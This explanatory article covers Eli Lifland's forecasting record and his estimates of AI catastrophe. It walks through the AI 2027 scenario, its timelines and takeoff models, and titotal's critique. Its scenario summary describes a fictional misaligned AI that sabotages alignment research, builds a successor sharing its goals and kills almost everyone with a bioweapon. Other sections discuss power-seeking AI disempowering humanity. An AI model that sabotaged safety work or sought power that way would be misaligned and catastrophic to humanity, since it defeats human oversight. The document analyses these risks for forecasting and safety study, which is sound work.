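# Eli Lifland's forecasts of AGI timelines and takeoff, and the AI 2027 scenario

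## Who is Eli Lifland, and what has he forecast about AI risk?

Eli Lifland is a forecaster and AI researcher who studies when AI systems will overtake human experts and what may follow. His best-known work is AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which an AI company automates its own research during 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. He works at the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Before that he competed in forecasting tournaments, where he was very successful on politics and economics but much less successful on AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

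Lifland's first research was on adversarial examples, small changes to an input that make a model fail. As a student he co-wrote TextAttack, an open-source toolkit for attacking language-processing systems this way. He then joined Ought, a lab that applied AI to open-ended reasoning, and worked on its research assistant, Elicit. He was also forecasting on the side, and the EA Forum's *Samotsvety Forecasting* page lists him, Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere as the main founders of Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong individual records. He also co-founded Sage, which builds forecasting tools and runs AI Digest, a site of interactive explainers.

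Sources differ on Lifland's role in the AI Futures Project. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours introduces Kokotajlo as its founder, and *Eli Lifland*, a profile from the research training programme MATS, calls Lifland a researcher. He was involved in the scenario from the start. In a 2026 interview for episode *50* of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, he dated the first version to early 2024, when he and Kokotajlo were doing most of the work and he wrote a first draft. He later specialised in the timelines and takeoff forecasts. The front page of the team's model at first displayed results from Lifland's parameters, and journalists reported them as Kokotajlo's, although the label beside the graphs named Lifland. The team has since put Kokotajlo's numbers in front.

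### How forecasters state and score a prediction

Judgmental forecasters estimate probabilities by judgment rather than by formula. They gather evidence, look for similar past cases, adjust for what is different this time, and state a probability. Scoring separates this from mere opinion. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the forecast and what happened, summed over the possible answers. If someone gives 80% to "yes" and 20% to "no", the score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08 if the answer is yes, and (0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28 if it is no. Lower is better, and a person who answers 50% every time gets 0.5.

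In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) chose 2027 as their most likely year, or mode, but their medians were somewhat later. The median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Someone who gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 5% to each of the next eleven years has a mode of 2027, but their median is the end of 2030, when the running total reaches 50%.

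The team divides progress toward superintelligence into milestones. The first in AI 2027 is the superhuman coder (SC), an AI that does any coding task the best company engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. Since December 2025 the team has used a weaker first milestone, the automated coder (AC). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Research also requires deciding which experiments are worth running, so the next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Then comes top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is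 the team's working definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The last milestone is superintelligence (ASI). Lifland said in the AXRP interview that its lead over the best human must be twice the best human's lead over the median human.

### The competitive record

Lifland's strongest results come from INFER, a platform for questions about technology and geopolitics that began as Foretell and is now the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In his *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022), Lifland reports that he ranked first on INFER's overall leaderboard and that Samotsvety won the first two seasons, against a field that included about 50 professional forecasters in 2021. His 2025 author note in AI 2027 still ranked him first of all time.

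The RAND Forecasting Initiative also publishes his scores on each question relative to the crowd. Across 40 questions that closed between October 2020 and September 2023, he beat the crowd on 26. His average margin was modest, about 0.03 of a Brier point, and without his five largest wins he would have scored worse than the crowd overall. On those five, he was right, or much less wrong than the crowd, about two candidates for China's top leadership, US trade with China, American opinion of China, and investment in facial recognition companies. He did clearly worse than the crowd on how many visas particular groups would receive. Staying near the crowd on most questions and being right on the few where you differ is a normal way to win a forecasting tournament.

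Lifland has also forecast on Good Judgment Open, a public platform that grew out of research on "superforecasters" (people with exceptional records on geopolitical questions). His Brier score there was 0.23, against a median of 0.301 for other forecasters on the same questions. On a yes/no question, that is like putting 66% on the right answer every time while the typical competitor puts 61%. He warned that the gap slightly overstates his skill, because he sometimes picked questions after other forecasters had told him the crowd was badly wrong. Some of his teammates did better. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* credits Jonathan Mann with a score of 0.156 against a median of 0.246.

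On Metaculus, another public platform, he ranked ninth overall in 2022, which he attributed to having forecast nearly every question for about a year. His accuracy there roughly matched that of the community's combined forecast. As a commenter on *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts* noted, this is impressive for one person trying to answer so many questions, because a combined forecast usually beats most of the people in it. He did less well when he had to give a range of possible values instead of a single probability, as a forecast of when AGI will arrive requires. Outcomes fell at the far ends of his ranges too often, or, as he put it, his tails were too short.

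Lifland did worse at forecasting AI itself. He finished 70th of 146 in a contest on the platform Hypermind, where the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had set questions about future scores on AI benchmarks. He and the crowd both badly underestimated progress on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. He concluded that he had overlooked how many easy improvements were available once GPT-3 drew people into the field. He had also neglected the base rate for new language benchmarks, which models tended to beat quickly. They passed the human score on one, SuperGLUE, in about a year and a half. The miss led him to move his median for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, eight years before his revised median.

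### How much a tournament record says about AGI

The INFER questions mostly close within about a year, their answers are published, and earlier years provide a base rate. Success on them is good evidence that a forecaster is well calibrated, careful with evidence, and willing to change their mind. But the questions don't test whether the forecaster can tell which abilities AI systems still lack or how hard those will be to develop. Lifland recognized this limitation in 2022, when he called his method of turning benchmark results into AGI dates "very brittle" because he was adjusting by how surprised he felt, without a clear model of what was missing.

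Later evidence supports this. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The superforecasters' strong record in geopolitics did not carry over to AI, so it would be odd to treat Lifland's INFER ranking as the main reason to believe his AI dates.

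In the post that introduced Samotsvety (2022) and its forecasts of AI risk, Lifland ranked the sources he would defer to. He put individuals with good judgment who had spent a great deal of time on the question first, naming Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, two researchers who had written long reports on it. Samotsvety's own combined forecasts came second and superforecasters third. He gave little weight to Metaculus because it lets anyone take part and, as he knew from experience, rewards shallow forecasts on very many questions. He guessed that fewer than a fifth of the people forecasting AI there had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. He also gave little weight to surveys of AI researchers, because he thought most experts do not regard forecasting very powerful AI as their job and so give incoherent answers.

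By 2024 he was questioning whether forecasting programmes achieve much at all. He argued that in a young field, most of the value comes from long investigation and new ways of framing the problem, rather than from the final number. A talented generalist cannot do that work in a few hours, in his view. He acknowledged that committing to a prediction makes people think harder and interpret later events better. His own move from tournaments to year-long modelling projects fits this view of forecasting.

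### The Carlsmith review

Lifland developed much of his thinking about catastrophe around Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* In this literature, an existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The report examines "APS systems", meaning AI that has advanced capabilities, makes plans, and understands its strategic situation, including what it could gain by acquiring power. Carlsmith split the path to such a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the six gives the probability that all of them happen.

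Lifland reviewed the report in September 2022 and filled in his own numbers. A panel of superforecasters did the same and revised its answers in May 2023.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Lifland | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 75% | 58% |
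| Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways (say, over $1 trillion of damage) | 65% | 90% | 25% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 80% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 40% |
| Whole chain | 5% | 30% | 1% |

(Each superforecaster figure is a separate median, so that column does not multiply to its total.)

Lifland's estimates give 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.30, nearly six times Carlsmith's result. The two agree on when the technology will come. Most of the gap comes from Lifland's higher figures for alignment difficulty, which is almost twice Carlsmith's, and disempowerment, which is exactly twice. The superforecasters' result is even further from Lifland's, although they thought APS systems more likely by 2070 than he did, because they expected people to notice and contain the problems.

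Lifland's main argument for higher numbers is about how the question is framed. Carlsmith's chain leads readers to ask how likely it is that some particular set of systems will disempower humanity. Good players of strategy board games look for "win conditions", positions from which victory is close to secure, and Lifland would similarly ask how the world gets to a stable state in which *nobody* deploys such a system. That state is much harder to reach when there are many developers. If ten of them each had an independent 90% chance of deploying safely, all ten would succeed only about 35% of the time. He added that readers avoid probabilities like 95% because they sound overconfident, even where the number of actors justifies them. Some disasters also fall outside the six steps, for instance when someone deploys a system that does not even look attractive. He therefore gave about 35–40% for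 any existential catastrophe through AI by 2070.

Carlsmith replied that thinking in terms of winning brings in too many other issues, such as misuse of aligned AI, mediocre futures, and risks unrelated to AI. He accepted that a state in which no actor deploys disempowering systems is necessary, and that his report could have stressed this more. Lifland conceded the point about scope but argued that one can ask which states are stable enough to avoid catastrophe without asking which are ideal. That seems right, and the many-actors argument still applies. How much it should add to the estimated risk is less clear, because developers' failures are not independent. Developers copy one another's methods, and one visible accident could make all of them more careful.

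Carlsmith moved in Lifland's direction a year later, raising his estimate to over 10%, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report. The other reviewers used the same framework but disagreed widely. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to over 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Kokotajlo, who was not yet Lifland's colleague, gave 65%.

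### Samotsvety's forecasts

The members of Samotsvety discussed Carlsmith's report section by section over several weekly meetings. Lifland expected a lot of scepticism and was surprised that almost all of them put the chance of disempowerment by 2070 at 5% or more. In September 2022 he surveyed eleven members, himself included, on five questions, three of them requested by the FTX Foundation, a charitable funder. The foundation defined AGI roughly as AI that transforms the world as much as cheap, complete substitutes for human labour would. In the other questions, "transformative AI" means roughly AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

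| Question | All 11 | 5 outsiders | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over by 2100, if no catastrophe strikes before APS systems exist | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, conditional on AGI being developed by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI being developed in the next 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
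| AGI being developed by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

To combine the answers, Lifland dropped the highest and lowest and took the geometric mean of the odds. For example, forecasts of 10% and 50% are odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. The geometric mean of those odds is 1 to 3, or 25%, while a plain average of the two forecasts would be 30%.

The "outsiders" are the five who, before joining, had not been heavily involved in effective altruism, the movement that did most to promote concern about AI risk. Lifland separated them out to check for in-group bias. They thought advanced AI was slightly more likely this century than the whole group did, but a takeover much less likely. Five people are too few to prove much, but the difference suggests that social ties influenced the group's headline number. After reading the same report and discussing it for weeks, people still gave probabilities ranging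 from 4% to 98% that AGI leads to catastrophe.

Superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave much lower probabilities of AI disaster than Samotsvety did. A discussion under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* compares the two groups. The tournament had more participants and used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers. Those who scored best also gave the lowest estimates of risk. But predicting one's peers well is weak evidence of accuracy, especially if, as Todd's comparison suggests, those peers were underestimating AI. Samotsvety's members had probably spent longer on the subject and knew more about the technology.

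### His own probability of catastrophe

Lifland gave several estimates in 2022, which differ in the outcomes and periods they cover. In July he expected his estimate of the chance of disaster by 2100 to end up between 20% and 60%. By early September he put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 35%. The 30% and the 35–40% from the Carlsmith review cover only the period to 2070. The broadest estimate came on 15 September, when Lifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, put his overall chance of existential catastrophe from AI at about 50%. It has no end date and covers every route to catastrophe through AI, not only takeover. It predates ChatGPT, so it would be a mistake to quote it as his present view.

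In the 2026 interview, Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI in control of the world would kill all humans below 50%. He reasoned that keeping people alive would take very few of the system's resources, so even a faint concern for them might be enough. A future in which humans survive without any power would still count as an existential catastrophe. His estimate also assumes that the AI is already misaligned, and he called himself "generally confused about the chance that alignment would go well".

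For a later scenario, Lifland built a simple model in which the chance of solving alignment depends on how well the company's leaders decide and how much computing power goes to alignment work, relative to what full-speed development would use. He had limited trust in the model. He has no way to tell which goals a given training process could produce or how strongly researchers can select among them, and these would be the core of such a model. He can extrapolate trends to forecast timelines, but he knows of no comparable trend for alignment.

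Several writers in effective altruism argued in 2022 that catastrophe is so likely and so near that concern for people alive today is reason enough to make preventing it the top priority. Lifland disagreed in an August 2022 post, *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*. He argued that someone who counts only present people may find that other causes do more good for the same money, including work on disasters that would kill a great many people without ending humanity's future.

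## How did AI 2027 forecast a superhuman coder, and what was wrong with the model?

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027 and soon takes over the company's research. As Lifland summarised the plot for AXRP, China steals the AI's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), cutting OpenBrain's lead to a few months. Staff then notice signs that the newest AI is misaligned and may be sabotaging alignment research. Someone quits and leaks a memo about it to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government people votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps going. The AI builds a successor that shares its goals, both countries hand their economies to AI, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain uses its short lead to switch to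 a safer way of developing AI, which works, although the company never has time to be sure. The team also tried to write a hopeful ending in which alignment takes more than a few months to solve, but couldn't make the geopolitics believable to themselves.

Many features of Lifland's early-2024 draft remained in the published scenario. Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision, and Thomas Larsen, who joined about six months in, worked with him and Lifland on the whole story. Romeo Dean, a computer science student, forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging. According to *AI 2027*, they wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and began again. They drew on comments from over 100 people and about 25 wargames, in which players take the roles of the main actors. Wargames can suggest how rival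 leaders might react to a theft or a misaligned AI, but they don't help forecast when a superhuman coder will exist.

The scenario's 2027 date came from Kokotajlo, whose median for AGI was 2027 when the writing began. By publication his median had slipped to 2028. Lifland's was about 2031 for AGI, down from the mid-2030s a year earlier, and 2030 for a superhuman coder. But 2027 was still roughly the team's mode, as the scenario's first footnote said, and according to a comment in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, it was too late to move the whole story back a year. Many readers still took the title for a median. The timelines model did not generate the date. Lifland told AXRP that he finished the model late and that it mainly explained the team's reasoning.

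### Extending the time-horizon trend

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used two methods to predict when a company would have a superhuman coder. The simpler one, "time-horizon extension", starts from work by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of mostly software tasks by how long they take skilled people. An AI's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to a given level. In early 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes.

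The forecasters then estimated the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland reasoned that an AI able to do six-month projects reliably could automate a company's coding. He raised this to ten years on METR's scale, because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people it timed were often new to the code and therefore slow. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years. Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough.

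They chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, between the seven months METR found for 2019–2025 and the 3.5 months it found for 2024 onward. If a working year is 2,000 hours, getting from 15 minutes to ten years takes about 16 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, those doublings would take 73 months and end in spring 2031. Reaching Jurkovic's lower bar takes about ten doublings, which would end around the start of 2029.

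They added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models than the ones they have released. They also assumed that AI would speed up the research itself. The uplift, which is the speed of software research with AI divided by its speed without AI, starts at about 1.1 and reaches 8.5 with a superhuman coder in Lifland's version. Nearly all these inputs are uncertain, so they ran the calculation many times, each time drawing a random value for each uncertain input from a range.

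Most of the early dates came from the possibility that the doublings themselves get faster. Lifland gave 45% to steady, exponential growth and 10% to a slowing trend. The other 45% went to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes 5 months. The next take 4.5, 4.05 and so on, and the total is

5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

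Infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point. It reaches ten years after about 41 months, compared with 81 if the doubling time stayed constant. The choice of threshold hardly matters, because raising it from ten years to a million adds less than nine months.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland gave significantly more weight to a second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It begins with RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of AI research engineering tasks, such as making chip code run faster. The forecasters counted RE-Bench as saturated at a score of 1.5, roughly what the best human could get in eight hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026. Each forecaster then chose their own range of dates for saturation, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

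An AI that saturates RE-Bench could still be far from a superhuman coder, because the benchmark's tasks are short, self-contained and automatically scored. The forecasters listed the remaining gaps and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, made its own estimates.

| Gap (median, in months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
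|---|---|---|---|
| Doing month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Running several linked projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Learning the company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

These add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The simulation's totals differ because the ranges have long upper tails and AI speeds up the work. FutureSearch expected the time-horizon gap to close sooner than Lifland did, but its date is later because it allowed more time for the abilities that METR's tasks mostly leave out.

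Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch explained the difference in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast*. He disagreed most about feedback. Companies train coding models with signals such as whether a program passes its tests. Schwarz argued that if a task takes a person six months, researchers may need about that long to produce training examples or check the AI's answers, so training can't go much faster. He also thought that a 20,000-line change to a huge codebase is a different kind of problem from a small change, and that teams of AI agents would have trouble dividing up work. Lifland partly agreed about feedback. He wrote that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him, but that the effect on real work had been smaller than he expected.

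The original medians for a superhuman coder were:

| Forecast (April 2025) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | August 2027 | 2027 | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| All things considered | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

Lifland's all-things-considered median was later than either model's because he thought the factors they left out, such as geopolitics, would more often slow progress than speed it up. He was also very uncertain. The 80% range from the benchmarks and gaps model ran from 2025 to beyond 2050.

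### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model. Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, then answered in detail that December in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025).

titotal's main target was the superexponential curve, for which the original forecast had offered thin support. METR's data showed a recent speed-up, but from only a few models. The forecasters also had an intuition that going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. A footnote added that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal noticed that this last point implies the opposite. If companies used to hold models back for longer, the older models existed well before their release dates, and true progress has been slower than it looks.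 Lifland withdrew the argument and conceded that his thinking had been underdeveloped.

Lifland defended the faster-than-exponential curve, and now thinks he should have given it more than a 45% chance. His main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would not start to fail at any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computing and research, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. Lifland and Jurkovic had doubted this argument in April because METR grades an AI on whether it succeeds, not whether it beats people, so even a superhuman AI might fail more often as tasks get longer.

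A thought experiment about human coders sped up 100 times helped change Lifland's mind. These coders could make 100 attempts in the time an ordinary coder needs for one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, at least one succeeds 87% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), provided the attempts are independent and the coders can recognise a success. Their success rate would stay above 80% even on tasks that ordinary coders almost always fail. Lifland also argued that very long tasks depend on a few general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can do a 1,000-year task already has most of what it needs for a 2,000-year one. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks, by contrast, may take a lot of new knowledge.

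This is a good argument that the curve eventually bends upward, but it is much weaker evidence about when, and the model had the curve bending from 15 minutes onward. Lifland checked his intuitions by estimating how hard various jumps are, without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. Comparing jumps of a few hours with jumps of a few weeks, he got doublings that each take 93% as long as the last. Comparing weeks with years, he got 70%. The original model used 90% in every superexponential run, with no uncertainty, because it seemed "roughly reasonable", as he told AXRP. By his own estimates, that was too aggressive at the short end. Small differences here matter a great deal. With a 5-month first doubling, changing 90% to 93% moves the infinite horizon from 50 months away to 71.

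titotal also pointed out that the starting horizon appears nowhere in the sum 5 / (1 − 0.9). Start at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes and the horizon still becomes infinite in 50 months. Lifland replied that the speed of doubling should depend on how capable the AI is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon must also lengthen the first doubling. This does remove the absurdity. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes, so the first doubling would take about 18 years and the infinite horizon would be 180 years away.

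Next, titotal ran the model backwards to check it against the past. The model implied that the research uplift was below 1 in earlier years, which would mean AI tools had been slowing researchers down, and the superexponential curve missed METR's historical data. Both problems came largely from a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the uplift *minus one* between today and the superhuman coder. Halfway from 1.1 to 8.5, that gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. The code interpolated the uplift itself and got √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06, so in the model AI sped up research far too early. Fixing this alone moved the median nine months later. The superexponential curve then fitted the past well, which Lifland attributed largely to luck, since he had never tested it.

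Even a good fit to past data would have been weak evidence for the forecast. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's results. They match the past about equally well, but by 2030 one reaches an infinite time horizon and the other only a few months. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed with this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog.

The team was more defensive about a graph on the AI 2027 website, which showed a rising curve of time horizons. Alexander and Kokotajlo later shared versions of it with new models plotted close to the line, as early evidence for the forecast. titotal found that the timelines model had not produced this curve. Lifland had drawn it as a simplified illustration and ran out of time to replace it. The team later found that a bug also made the curve rise too fast in 2025. They apologised, but argued that the mistake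 had understated their case, because the new models would have looked further ahead of the real model's central path. They are right about the direction of the error, but most people who saw the graph could not have known it was only an illustration. The new results were also mostly evidence about how fast horizons were doubling, not about whether each doubling was taking less time than the last.

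titotal objected that the forecasters had guessed the ceiling of the S-shaped RE-Bench curve, and that they had entered saturation dates into the simulation by hand instead of using the fit. Lifland defended both choices as reasonable uses of judgment. But he basically agreed that the RE-Bench step had no purpose, because the forecast could have started from current time horizons. He blamed time pressure and left the step out of the next model. The concession was significant because the method he trusted more started from RE-Bench.

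titotal and Lifland never agreed on whether the exercise was worthwhile. titotal wanted a model to have strong theory or a good record behind it before anyone based life decisions on it. Lifland answered that people can't avoid such decisions. He argued that someone choosing whether to start law school is implicitly betting on when AGI will arrive, and he would rather combine a flawed model with intuition than use intuition alone. That justifies publishing a rough model, but readers also need to know how rough it is. The team didn't add an explicit warning until December 2025, when it said the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

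An AI safety researcher who commented on the reply thought it more likely than not that superintelligence needs at least one more breakthrough in the underlying technology. Nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come from a trend in time horizons, so allowing for one would spread the forecast over a wider range of dates and lower the probability assigned to the next few years.

### The error about research automation

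Lifland credited another reader, Peter Johnson, with pointing out the most consequential mistake before titotal's critique appeared. The model assumed that if AI doubles the speed of software research, software improves twice as fast. Lifland told AXRP that this ignores diminishing returns. Uplift compares a team's progress with AI to what it would achieve without AI at the same moment, not to progress several years earlier, when easier improvements were still available. Even a million-fold uplift would achieve very little if software were already close to its theoretical limit.

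Lifland's correction assumes that each doubling of cumulative research effort gives the same amount of progress. Suppose a field has built up 100 units of effort and adds 10 a year. The next doubling takes ten years, or five with a 2x uplift. But the doubling after that, from 200 to 400, takes ten years even with the uplift, so progress falls back to its original pace. Under the first model, that doubling would have taken five years.

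Lifland put this correction into an updated model in May 2025. The correction alone moved the median 13 months later in the time-horizon-extension model and 8 months later in the benchmarks-and-gaps model. He also made superexponential growth less likely at the start and more likely at longer horizons. With these and a few smaller changes, the time-horizon-extension median became February 2029, about a year and a half later than in April, and the benchmarks-and-gaps median became March 2030, about a year and a quarter later.

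The update still contained the interpolation bug. Once the team fixed that too, the median from time-horizon extension was November 2029, more than two years after the original August 2027. The model's probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

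## How fast does he expect AI to go from coding to superintelligence, and who disagrees?

In AI 2027, OpenBrain goes from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to superintelligence in December. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explained why they thought this plausible and gave a median of about a year for the whole takeoff. They assumed that training compute stops growing, so all the progress has to come from software, meaning better algorithms and data. AI improves the software, which makes AI more capable and so able to improve the software faster. If this loop is strong enough, it leads to a software-driven intelligence explosion. Most of the disagreement is about whether the loop is strong enough without more chips.

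### The 2025 takeoff forecast

The forecast places another milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), between the superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence. The SIAR's lead over the company's best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the median researcher. For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need without AI help or additional chips. They then divided that time by the factor by which AI speeds up all software research.

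| Step | Humans alone (median) | 80% range | Uplift, start to end | With AI (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years, or 0 if the SC is already a SAR | 1.5–10 years | 5x to 25x | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 2.3–380 years | 25x to 250x | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 2.4–1,000,000 years | 250x to 2,000x | 0.16 years |

(The 80% range in the top row leaves out the case in which the SC is already a SAR.)

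At a steady 5x uplift, the four human years in the top row would take 0.8 years. But the uplift grows as the AI improves. If it rises smoothly from 5x to 25x, the average pace is about ten times the human pace and the step takes 0.4 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland also gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, which lowers the median to 0.3 years. On AXRP in 2026, Lifland recalled this step from memory as about three human years at 5x, or 0.6 years. He described the method correctly, but the published figure is half that, mostly because it includes the rise in uplift.

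The length of the whole takeoff is very uncertain. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

To get the 5x estimate, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster. The company would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next, so research overall would speed up far less. They guessed at the separate gains from concentrating chips on one project at a time, running smaller experiments and catching bugs early. Together these gains came to 5.8x, which they lowered to 5x. The same method gave 417x for a superhuman researcher. They rejected that as too high and acknowledged that the result also cast some doubt on the 5x.

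They based the 25x on surveys instead. Five current or former employees of AI companies guessed how much faster AI would progress if the company had 30 copies of every employee, each working 30 times as fast. Their answers averaged about 5x. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because roughly half of progress comes from compute rather than software, then multiplied it by 2.5 because every copy would be as good as the best researcher. They based the 2.5 on a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The friends' median answer was that a company staffed entirely by its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed entirely by median ones. Both samples are tiny, and the forecasters' friends may well share their outlook.

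Lifland told AXRP that the human-only years were the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know even how to ask about them. Kokotajlo supplied some of the figures, and Lifland extrapolated the others from them. The 19-year figure, for example, starts from a guess that ten years of research produce an AI as good as the company's median researcher and five more produce a superhuman one. Those five years multiply total research by 1.5, from 10 years to 15. The next step is twice as large, so it multiplies the total by 1.5², or 2.25, from 15 years to about 34, which adds 19 years. If the five years had been ten, the same calculation would have given 60.

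To the extent the forecast represents one person's view, it is closer to Kokotajlo's than to Lifland's. FutureSearch's forecasters expected a somewhat slower takeoff, with medians of 0.55 years from SC to SAR and one year from SAR to SIAR.

### Research taste and runaway progress

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts timelines and takeoff together. It allows for growth in compute, drops the human-only years, and treats coding and research taste separately. Coding includes all the work of building and running experiments. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments, and at interpreting the results.

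Extra coding labour soon runs out of experiments to work on. Lifland recalled on AXRP that, in the model, a company with unlimited coding labour but only today's chips and research taste would speed up its software research by about 15x. Better taste gets more out of the same chips, so in the model a company with five times better taste learns five times as much from each unit of experiment compute. Taste must have a limit too, but Lifland thinks that limit is much further off, so he expects any very fast takeoff to come mostly from better taste.

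Whether taste alone can keep progress accelerating depends on two numbers, M and β. Software efficiency, S, is how much capability a company gets from a given amount of training compute. Each tenfold gain in S improves the AI's taste enough to multiply research effort by 10^M. But easy discoveries come first, so each tenfold gain also requires 10^β times as much accumulated research, R. In symbols,

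S ∝ R^(1/β) and research effort ∝ S^M.

Research effort is the rate at which R grows, so with compute fixed

dR/dt ∝ S^M ∝ R^(M/β).

If M equals β, research grows exponentially. If M is larger, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and in theory R becomes infinite at a finite date. If M is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

Each tenfold gain in software efficiency therefore takes 10^(β − M) times as long as the last. Suppose β is 1 and the first tenfold gain takes 12 months. If M is 1.2, each gain takes 63% as long as the one before, so the next three take 7.6, 4.8 and 3 months, and infinitely many gains, including the first, would fit into 33 months. If M is 0.8, each gain takes 58% longer than the one before, so the next three take 19, 30 and 48 months. Real progress would stop at some physical limit, but a company could be far past human ability by then.

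Lifland estimates M from how much taste varies among human researchers and how quickly AI moves through that range. In the 2025 survey of friends, the difference in taste alone between a company of median researchers and a company of the best researchers was a factor of 3.25. If AI crosses that gap while software becomes three times as efficient, M is log 3.25 / log 3, or about 1.07. If crossing it takes a tenfold gain in efficiency, M is only 0.51. Lifland said essentially nobody had publicly studied this speed for research taste, so he judged it from how quickly AI had passed through the human range in other fields. He estimates β by starting the simulation in the 2010s and choosing a value that reproduces the progress since then.

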